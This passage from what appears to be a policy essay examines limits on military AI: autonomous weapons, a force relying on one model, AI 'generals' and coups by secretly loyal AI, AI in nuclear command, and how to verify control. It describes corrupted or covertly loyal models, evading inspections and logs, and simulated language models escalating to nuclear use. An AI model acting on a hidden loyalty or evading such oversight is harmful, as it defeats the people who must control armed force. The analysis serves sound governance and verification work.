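The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's action was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it couldn't punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear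 that case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Suppliers have lost much of their leverage, whatever the courts decide. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. A supplier can still decline to sell, but would find it hard to enforce a limit after delivery.

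### Which lines armies have already crossed

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list more than a dozen AI-enabled systems that militaries had deployed by 2024. Several, including the Pentagon's Project Maven and Israel's Lavender, support command and targeting. A red line against using AI to find, identify or select targets would therefore come too late.

Armies also crossed the line against strikes without human approval decades ago, but only for some targets. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, looks for enemy radars and crashes into them. Defensive guns can fire at incoming rockets automatically. These weapons follow simple rules and attack distinctive objects, so few people campaign against them.

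The evidence on vehicles and people is much less certain. Russia has widely used its Lancet drone in Ukraine, and the drone reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. A UN panel reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used Turkish Kargu drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that the drones had chosen and killed anyone on their own. Activists cited by the Associated Press in November say that forces in conflict zones have deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but only in select instances. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't.

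Part of the difficulty is that a drone's wreckage doesn't show whether a person chose the target. The same drone may attack with a person's authorisation on one mission and without it on the next. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* says that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their mode. A rule should therefore apply to modes and missions, since a list of banned models would be of little use.

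### The military case against limits

The simplest argument for autonomy is speed. If 200 drones attacked a base within two minutes and an officer needed 15 seconds to check each one before approving a shot, the base would need 25 officers doing nothing else, and 50 against 400 drones. The argument is very strong for this kind of defence, which the ICRC's approach would mostly allow. It is weaker for attacks that staff plan over several days, although any slow procedure may miss a target that appears briefly and then hides.

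The second argument concerns jamming, and the war in Ukraine has made it hard to dismiss. A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks that AI-enabled weapons have become necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. If the radio link fails, a drone without autonomy is likely to miss or crash.

An operator can still approve a target, such as a tank, before jamming cuts the link. The drone can then follow that tank through the last few kilometres on its own, and the operator loses only the ability to call off the attack. Jamming is a good argument for this kind of weapon. It is a weaker argument for letting a drone choose new targets after losing contact, but armies will be tempted to allow that where jamming covers the entire route.

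The third argument is that rivals won't comply, so an army that waits for approvals could lose to one that doesn't. According to Hiebert, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration at the latest international summit on responsible military AI, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused. Researchers at Georgetown University found thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, some of them for AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

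This objection is the hardest of the three to answer, because an outsider can't easily check whether an enemy's drones wait for a person's approval. But it applies to some limits more than others. An unreliable weapon that hits its own side is a disadvantage whatever the enemy does, and splitting a force among several control systems may even help against a rival that is good at hacking.

### Measuring a whole force

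All the limits so far apply to a single weapon or a single attack. An army could respect every one of them and still become dangerously dependent on one AI system. For example, it might have 100,000 drones that each strike only after a soldier approves the target, but use one model to find and identify the targets for 70,000 of them. If an attacker corrupts that model, thousands of soldiers will approve the wrong targets even though they are following the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would at least bring the shared model under review.

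One way to measure a force's autonomy is the share of its strikes in which nobody approved the specific target. This needs some care. Suppose that an army's weapons fire as follows:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire at incoming rockets | 600 | 100 |
| Other strikes without approval of the target | 20 | 40 |
| Strikes with approval | 380 | 360 |
| Share without approval, all fire | 62% | 28% |
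| Share without approval, leaving out fire at rockets | 5% | 10% |

The overall share falls by more than half because the enemy fired fewer rockets, while the share that matters doubles. A tripwire would have to use the share that matters, and preferably count attacks on people separately. An army that agreed on a limit of 8 percent would exceed it in the second month, and commanders would have to return some missions to individual approval.

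An army could cheat by writing broader approvals, so that one signature covers 50 vehicles. The measure should also include the average number of targets per approval. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle because no army will publish these figures during a war. The observer would have to be an internal inspector or a legislative committee with security clearances. The Senate draft's target records would make the calculation possible.

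The share of a force under one control system is the military version of the largest shared control channel. An inspector could estimate how much of the force's total striking power a single model, update server or set of command credentials could direct. Counting machines would be inadequate because one bomber can matter more than 1,000 small drones. The limit might be 25 percent, for example, and an army that exceeded it would have to divide the channel before connecting more weapons to it.

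Recent American decisions could both reduce and increase reliance on a single AI system. Trump's memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors and calls for models from several suppliers. But it also calls for agencies to share AI technologies across missions where possible, which could put the same model in many places. Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In early December, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command would make a single control system easier to introduce, though it wouldn't require one.

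Commanders have good reasons to want their units on a common system. The units can see each other, which reduces friendly fire, and they can concentrate an attack more quickly. A 25 percent limit would reduce these benefits, so an army might accept separate models and update servers but insist on a shared map.

### AI generals and coups

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a categorical ban on "AI generals", systems that issue battlefield commands to human soldiers. They argue that language models make things up, are vulnerable to manipulation and often sound more certain than they should, while people tend to trust them too much. An AI commander could also make it unclear who was responsible for a disaster and discourage officers from dissenting. They see little demonstrated benefit to offset these risks.

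The ban is clearer than most red lines, but it leaves uncertain whether recommendations count as orders. The description of AI generals includes systems that make strategic recommendations, and armies already use AI to plan operations. A ban on orders alone would let a colonel forward the model's plan unchanged, while a ban that included recommendations would cover software that several armies depend on. Routine instructions are another problem, since an app that directs a military truck driver to take the next left is technically giving a soldier an order.

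A tripwire could measure the share of orders to attack, advance or withdraw that an AI system drafted and no officer changed, leaving out routine instructions. It could be stricter for larger units, perhaps allowing unchanged AI drafts for a squad's patrol route but none for a brigade. Inspectors could use a high share to decide which headquarters to visit, but it wouldn't prove that officers had stopped thinking, because the drafts might be good.

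Human soldiers can refuse an order, whoever wrote it, but robots might not. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with Lukas Finnveden for Forethought, raises this concern. People who seize power have usually needed many others to help them or stand aside, and some of those people may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need far fewer allies. The risk is highest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly trained them to serve a particular person, or if only a few people have access to the most powerful ones.

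Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to help with a coup, and to write them into model specifications and government contracts. They also propose audits for secret loyalties, more outside oversight of developers, and buying AI from several providers. These safeguards are sensible, but none sets a level of military automation beyond which further automation must stop.

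A tripwire might track how many people must cooperate to deploy armed force. An operation by 1,000 soldiers needs hundreds of willing participants, while one by 1,000 armed robots might need only five operators, or one person with the right password. A government could agree to require separate authorisation for any order to deploy more than 100 armed robots inside the country, for example from the defence ministry, a military commander and a judge, each holding a different key. An inspector could test whether the robots reject an order that carries only two of the three keys.

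In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon feared that a company might secretly alter a model that the armed forces rely on, which is one way a secret loyalty could arise. Taking that power away from suppliers is reasonable. But if the government then has sole control of the models, nobody outside it can check whose orders the models will follow, so the audits would have to include people who answer to the legislature or the courts. A three-key rule would also need an exception for invasion, and a leader planning a coup would have a strong incentive to claim falsely that an invasion was under way.

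## Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with people

Governments accept this limit more widely than any other on military AI. Requiring a person to decide doesn't slow down anything armies do every day, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The harm from a mistaken launch is also obvious. And only nine states have nuclear weapons, so fewer governments have to agree than in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which have to satisfy 128 countries.

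### The order and the information behind it

A nuclear launch depends on an order and on a great deal of information. A leader decides, officers transmit the decision, and crews carry it out. The information includes readings from missile-warning satellites and radars, analysts' interpretations of those readings, and the briefing the leader hears.

A rule that keeps people in control of the information behind an order to use nuclear weapons is much harder to write than one that keeps them in control of the order itself, because so many systems supply that information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Shanahan adds that a very large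 number of ordinary sensors and networks feed into those systems or could do so.

### What governments have promised

In a 2022 paper submitted to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to extend the promise to warnings and analysis, but the governments did not define which actions are critical, and they did not mention AI in the promise.

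In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had reportedly been reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment, but in May 2026 it told the NPT conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its handling of nuclear weapons and called this an "immutable constant", as Kimball reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball is the executive director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear restraint.

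Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The section is binding law in form, but it states a policy and has no reported test or penalty. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have gone further by banning the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Members introduced it in both houses in spring 2023, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

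Diplomats have struggled with even a single sentence on the subject. The United States put the 2022 wording into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before the launch that November. American officials said the matter needed much more discussion, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons disliked the sentence because they feared that insisting on a human decision to use nuclear weapons would make such a decision seem legitimate.

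| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT paper, 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Informing and executing decisions | Not binding |
| Seoul summit text, September 2024 | More than 60 countries, including those three and Pakistan | The same wording | Not binding |
| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision | Not binding |
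| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decisions | US law, as a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | General Assembly | Urges nuclear states to publish policies on human control of command systems that use AI | Not binding |
| National report, May 2026 | Russia | The human role in nuclear weapons generally | Not binding |

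No treaty requires any of the nine nuclear-armed states to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with a person. According to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons by October 2025. Pakistan's position rests mainly on its support for the Seoul text.

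This autumn's summits have added less than the headlines suggest. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi set up a channel for talks on AI risks in September. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not quote him mentioning nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is surely a major operation, so the understanding ought to cover it, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it will work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also announced agreements on nuclear risks that month (Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and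 Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China*, 2026), but the reported outline does not link them to AI.

### How AI could shape a launch without ordering one

Software can first influence the decision to use nuclear weapons when a sensor detects something hot and fast, and the software has to classify it as a missile, a space rocket or a fault. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A better model might have avoided the error, but it might also have shown the same error with more confidence.

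How far to trust an alarm depends on what else is happening. Suppose that a model detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1 percent.

In a severe crisis, with a one in 1,000 chance of attack that day, the same alarm would be about 91 percent likely to be real. The model's reading is identical in both cases, so the probability that the alarm is real depends almost entirely on a political judgement about how likely the other side is to attack. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. There have been too few nuclear crises to train or test a model on.

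A model could also draw up the options. Kimball worries that a president with little time might receive a list of counterstrikes devised by algorithms. If the list leaves out waiting for more evidence, or puts it last, the president still makes the decision but from a worse list. People under stress also tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Language models may be particularly poor at drawing up these options. In a King's College London study, they resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time in simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Simulations are very different from a real command post, but the result is a good reason not to give such models this job.

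AI's influence can also be hidden. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on troop movements, and that summary might go into a longer assessment that somebody later reads to the president. Shanahan warns that nobody in the room may know AI shaped the assessment. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

It is unclear how far AI has already been integrated into nuclear command. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was integral to the command's mission of analysing vast data streams. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are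 Critical* describes the integration as under way. All three accounts could be right, since a command can use AI heavily for analysis while keeping it out of formal decision procedures.

### How few minutes are left

Time pressure is worst under launch on warning, the option of firing missiles before the incoming warheads land. The traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response is roughly 15 to 30 minutes, according to AI Frontiers. The table gives an illustrative breakdown of how officers might use the shorter window.

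| Minutes | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Sensors detect a launch and software classifies it | Determine whether there is an alarm at all |
| 2–6 | Analysts check it against a different type of sensor | Merge the readings into one confidence score |
| 6–10 | Officers reach the leader, explain the warning and present options | Write the summary and rank the options |
| 10–15 | The leader decides | Answer the leader's questions |

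The leader has five minutes to decide, and would have 20 if the window were 30 minutes long. AI Frontiers predicts that hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors, will cut the window to less than ten minutes. An eight-minute window would close before the leader's briefing ended. Neighbouring countries may have even less time. When India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether one carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister.

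AI could give some of this time back. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that it could improve how warning systems process and verify information. If a model cut the first two steps from six minutes to two, the leader would have nine minutes instead of five. But analysts might have used those four minutes to notice that the alarm was false, which the leader is less qualified to do. The leader also might not get the extra time, because the armed forces might use it to plan a faster launch. And faster analysis can produce more material than anyone can absorb. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, list a flood of information among the ways current AI could overwhelm leaders in a crisis.

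A government could gain far more time by giving up launch on warning, as Kimball recommends. A leader who is willing to wait for confirmed explosions has hours or days to decide, and a false alarm becomes clear within half an hour. But land-based missiles might not survive the wait, which is a serious problem for a state with few missiles at sea. It is less serious for the United States, whose submarines are hard to find, although better AI for tracking submarines could change that. Su and colleagues report that states seem to be holding on to launch on warning more firmly.

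### Proposals that go beyond "human in the loop"

SIPRI researchers made two sets of proposals in 2025. In March, Su and colleagues suggested a two-tier approach. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then tell each other which uses of AI worry them most and agree on technical red lines for particular command or delivery systems. One such red line could bar states from relying on a learned model alone for missile warnings.

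The October report has more specific measures:

- An international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to include any autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.
- National declarations on how each state uses AI in its nuclear forces, perhaps with the UN Security Council's endorsement.
- Hotlines for incidents that involve AI, which could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan.
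- Rules of conduct modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea.

The ban would be easiest to adopt now, because Su and colleagues believe that no autonomous nuclear system is yet in operation. Russia is reportedly developing one, a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. Extending the ban to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons would close a loophole, but armies would resist because it would also affect drones they want for conventional war. The rules of conduct look promising because one navy can see whether another's underwater drones keep their distance without knowing anything about their software.

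In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough, and criticizes the principle for lacking agreed definitions and accountability. Kimball calls for independent audits and regular reports by military officials, as well as automatic "tripwires" or "firebreaks" inside command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that no person has approved. These are closer to safety catches than to thresholds that trigger an agreed response. The proposals would also physically separate AI that assists with early warning from launch systems, and rule out using AI to select nuclear targets.

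Physical separation is the best of these ideas for preventing an accidental launch, but it does not help if the model gives a false warning and the president believes it, because the launch order will be properly authorised. Kimball is also concerned that the Pentagon's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems could make a cyberattack on one look like an attack on the other. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for turning the broad political principle into operational safeguards.

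### Would leaders ever give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed to the ban easily because it prohibits something no leader wants to do. Politicians rarely doubt their own judgement, and an elected one who proposed handing this decision to a machine would probably lose office. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none on nuclear decisions. Most nuclear targets are also large and chosen in advance, so AI's ability to find small moving ones is of little use.

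This argument is persuasive about peacetime, except for a leader who expects to be killed in the first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to get a launch order through if the country's leaders were killed, though duty officers reportedly still had a part in it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) raises another possible motive, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would retaliate if it meant losing a dozen cities, and automating the retaliation would give it less reason for doubt.

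So the ban probably adds little today, but it has almost no downside and would make a later reversal easier to notice. The argument is weaker for AI advice. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, but a leader with five minutes to decide may have no independent judgement. AI Frontiers also accepts that AI makes a human decision to start a nuclear war more likely, through arms races, miscalculation and speed.

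### What a tripwire could measure

Su and colleagues think it is practically impossible, even among cooperating states, to get the access needed to verify AI's role in nuclear systems. A tripwire would therefore need either an observer inside the government or a quantity that outsiders can measure.

An inside observer could measure how often staff catch a model's mistakes. For example, a warning centre might run 20 drills a year in which the model reports an attack that the other sensors don't support. If staff endorsed the false report more than once, commanders would have thirty days to take the model out of the warning process. Inspectors with security clearances, answering to the legislature, could watch the drills. The centre would have to use a separate simulator, because in 1979 a training scenario got onto live American warning computers and looked like a real Soviet attack. But staff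 who know they are in a simulator will be more suspicious than usual, so the drills would overstate how often they catch mistakes in real operations.

The same inspectors could time how long the leader has to decide after the briefing ends, which would directly measure the time in which a person could refuse. If rehearsals regularly left less than ten minutes (an illustrative figure), the government would have to remove launch on warning from its plans until it had restored the margin. But the states with the least time would fall below the minimum at once, and they are the ones most afraid of waiting.

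Outsiders can measure much less. They can count how many of the nine nuclear-armed governments have published a policy of the kind the General Assembly requested, and check whether each policy covers warning and analysis as well as the order to use nuclear weapons. This only tests what governments say, but outsiders could see if a government withdrew or narrowed its policy.

Outsiders can also look for signs of how quickly a state could launch. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles needs longer, whatever software it runs. Some analysts see India's move to sealed canisters, which let crews keep warheads fitted to mobile missiles, as a step towards launch on warning. Rivals could agree to treat a rise in the share of weapons ready to fire within 15 minutes as grounds for urgent talks. That share would show how much time the people in command had left themselves to question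 a machine's output, though it would not directly measure their use of AI, and rivals would often have to estimate it.

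## How a crossing could be detected

Observers can count missiles, robots and batteries, but they can't tell from the count who decides when those machines act, and a software update can change that overnight. Most of the five main sources of evidence are better for finding machines than for establishing who controls them.

| Source | What it can show about machines | What it can show about control |
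|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Number, type and location, if the owner is honest | What the owner knows and admits |
| Inspections | Whether the declared machines are there | Who is in control during the visit |
| Records | Which machines ran, and when | Who or what issued each command, if the log is complete |
| Independent sensing | Large machines and busy sites | Hints, such as many machines changing behaviour at once |
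| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and stocks | Secret settings and sham approvals |

### Declarations

Owners have to declare what they have before anyone can check whether they are telling the truth. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on declarations because many chemicals that could be used in weapons are also used in pesticides or medicines. Owners must declare a plant if in the previous year it made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. British law requires companies to supply this information and admit international inspectors. Officials deal with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Collecting a yearly list of the AI models that can switch a utility's equipment without approval might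 take a similar amount of work.

Declarations can fail badly, as they did in Syria. Since 2014, the convention's inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations. They had resolved only seven by March 2026, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme.

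*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared activity is what the owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared activity. The second is usually harder. For a power grid, the first check would confirm that a declared model controls only 300 MW, and the second that no other model controls anything. Even an honest utility, like the owner of a robot, may not know who can change its software, so suppliers should file their own declarations and a regulator should look for mismatches.

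### Inspections

The best precedent for keeping count of machines is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it limited each side to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Inspectors visited a sample of the military units and depots that each side had declared, 1,899 for NATO and 1,507 for the former Warsaw Pact states. Each country had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of its declared units in the first 120 days, and eventually 15 percent a year.

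Researchers at SIPRI worked out how much a sample like this could reveal. If a share p of the units hold too many weapons, and inspectors visit n units at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one unit in ten is in violation, five visits have a 41 percent chance of finding one and 40 visits have a 99 percent chance. If it is one in a hundred, even 100 visits have only a 63 percent chance. NATO could make 301 inspections in the first phase. If it used its full allowance for surprise visits to undeclared places, 256 would be left for declared units, giving about a 92 percent chance of finding a violation at that lower rate. (The formula assumes that a visit to a guilty unit always exposes it.)

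Hiding weapons at fewer places also makes them more conspicuous. An army that wanted 10 percent more tanks than the treaty allowed, and kept the extra ones at 1 percent of its units, would need about ten times the permitted number at each. SIPRI's researchers thought that other means, such as satellites, would surely detect that. This is more encouraging for limits on the number of robots or batteries than for limits on AI control, because a model that has quietly taken over a hundred sites takes up no more space than one that has taken over a single site.

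The treaty's members had removed more than 58,000 weapons by May 1996, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which attributes much of this to the end of the Cold War and shrinking budgets. Inspectors also rarely had to deal with a determined cheat. Of the 274 inspections that American teams apparently led up to March 1996, only 16 were challenge inspections, which are used to look into undeclared places. In December 2007 Russia announced that it would stop supplying data and admitting inspectors, and in 2023 it withdrew from the treaty.

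The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The treaty let a host keep inspectors out of any room whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. This was reasonable for tanks, which wouldn't fit through such doors, but a server that controls 10,000 robots would. An inspector who can read a company's control software could also copy it, whereas seeing a tank reveals little about how to build one.

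The biggest difference from weapons inspections is that software changes leave no physical trace. Converting a pesticide plant to make nerve agent requires work on the equipment and leaves residues. In August 2025, eight months after the Assad government fell, a sample from an undeclared Syrian site tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Inspectors under an earlier missile treaty could tell two types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about data centres, where permitted and prohibited computations look alike, whereas inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is. An owner could switch a robot fleet back to supervised mode before inspectors reached the site.

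Inspectors could still test control directly by asking a control room to approve nothing for an hour and watching the equipment. If breakers keep opening on a model's commands, the model has execution authority, whatever the utility declared. The inspectors would first have to identify the relays and other fixed automation, which should keep working during the test.

The test result is valid only until the next software update, so inspectors would have to repeat the test often. Chemical weapons inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That pace can work for factories, which take time to convert, but it would be far too slow for software that changes every week. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on the update servers, where one visit could show which versions went to thousands of machines.

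### Logs and hardware checks

Records can cover the weeks between inspections. A useful log entry for a switching action would include the time, the command, the version of the model that proposed it, the person who approved it and the information on that person's screen.

A chip in the equipment could make the log hard to alter. It would compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry combined with the previous fingerprint, then sign the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. If somebody later deleted an entry, the fingerprints after it would no longer match. Matching fingerprints and valid signatures would show that nobody had changed the record since the chip signed it. The record could still be incomplete, because the operator might have a second controller that writes no log, and the person named in an entry might not have read anything.

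Hardware attestation checks the software itself. When a machine starts, a protected chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it, and an inspector compares this with the fingerprint of a version that experts have examined. An undeclared update would show up immediately. But "supervised" and "autonomous" may be two settings in the same program, so the fingerprint has to include the settings. A robot could also pass the check while taking its plans from an unexamined model in the cloud.

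Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider extending this idea to weapons. They propose pairing an AI chip with a second processor that can verifiably report what the AI chip has done, or restrict what it will do. States might use this to prove to each other that their drones keep a human in the loop. If the processor only reports, a state could stop the reports and break its commitment at any moment. A processor that also enforces the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but Aarne and Petrie call this speculative. It is unclear how to turn an arms control commitment into a rule that a chip can check, whether a chip could detect that it is flying a drone, or how to prevent an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out.

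Someone would also have to check that the processors were genuine. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. By the same formula as for tanks, if an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If the attacker needed only 100, the chance would drop to about 10 percent.

The technology is more advanced for data centres, but it isn't ready there either. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. One is built into the chips, two rely on separate devices that intercept network traffic or measure things like power use, and three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the first three layers until there is much more research and testing. Their methods might eventually cover a large model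 that plans for a whole fleet from a data centre, but they wouldn't cover a model small enough to run on the robot.

Verification can create its own dangers. A live connection between a regulator and every utility's control system would attract hackers for the same reason as RAND's proposed connection for taking over robots, so it should only send logs from the utilities to the regulator.

### Sensing from outside

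Satellites are good at counting large objects in the open. SIPRI's researchers noted that the best American and Soviet satellites could identify each kind of weapon that the European treaty limited. Satellites would be much less useful for monitoring robots, which mostly work indoors. Electricity use might reveal more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes power monitoring, among other methods, to find hidden AI chips. A factory that draws full power every night while its car park is empty would also warrant an inspection, because it may be running without human workers.

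Timing is probably the best clue outsiders have about who is in control. If 20,000 batteries belonging to ten utilities all change their behavior within the same few minutes, they may well share a model or an update server, even if the declarations list ten separate systems. They could also be reacting to the same electricity price, which an analyst would have to rule out. If equipment always acts half a second after a model's recommendation, nobody is reviewing the recommendations. A delay of 30 seconds would prove much less, because an operator could easily program one.

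### People who know

Employees often know things that no sensor would pick up, such as a password that bypasses the approval screen, or a manager's instruction to approve everything on the night shift. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical weapons programme told the inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked Syria to keep the cylinders in place, but security problems delayed their visit until late January. By then the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Software can be deleted much faster than gas cylinders can be removed, so a regulator that receives a tip should copy the logs the same day.

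Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes are simple and could start now, but that how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret shared by 100 people has an 87 percent chance of coming out that year. With five people, the chance is about 10 percent. Automation reduces the number of people who know, so whistleblowers become less useful where AI has taken over most of the work. Regulators would benefit from setting up these programmes early and including the staff of software suppliers.

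### Approval without real review

A limit on execution authority has little effect if people approve whatever a model recommends. When a model is right nearly every time, its reviewers learn that checking rarely changes anything. Approving takes one click, while refusing may require a written explanation. An engineer who refuses a good recommendation has to answer for the cost, but one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the model. As a company adds equipment, an engineer might end up with 400 recommendations an hour, or nine seconds for each. Engineers also gradually lose their manual skills, which makes subtle mistakes harder for them to notice.

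Experiments confirm that even trained people can defer too much to AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 percent correctly, and the most experienced about 45 percent. The study was small, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But the radiologists could see the original scans, whereas an engineer or officer may see only the model's summary.

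*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to soldiers. Still, the results suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make reviewers more likely to rely on it too much.

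The easiest way for an observer to measure the quality of review is approval time, which most systems already record. If checking the neighbouring power lines takes 40 seconds and most approvals come within ten seconds, the engineers usually aren't checking them. A long approval time is weaker evidence of careful review, since the engineer may have been doing something else.

The refusal rate is harder to interpret. If a model is wrong once in 200 recommendations and reviewers catch four mistakes out of five, they will refuse about four recommendations in every 1,000. A rate of zero could mean that reviewers catch nothing or that the model made no mistakes that month. A minimum refusal rate would be a bad rule, because staff would meet it by refusing recommendations at random.

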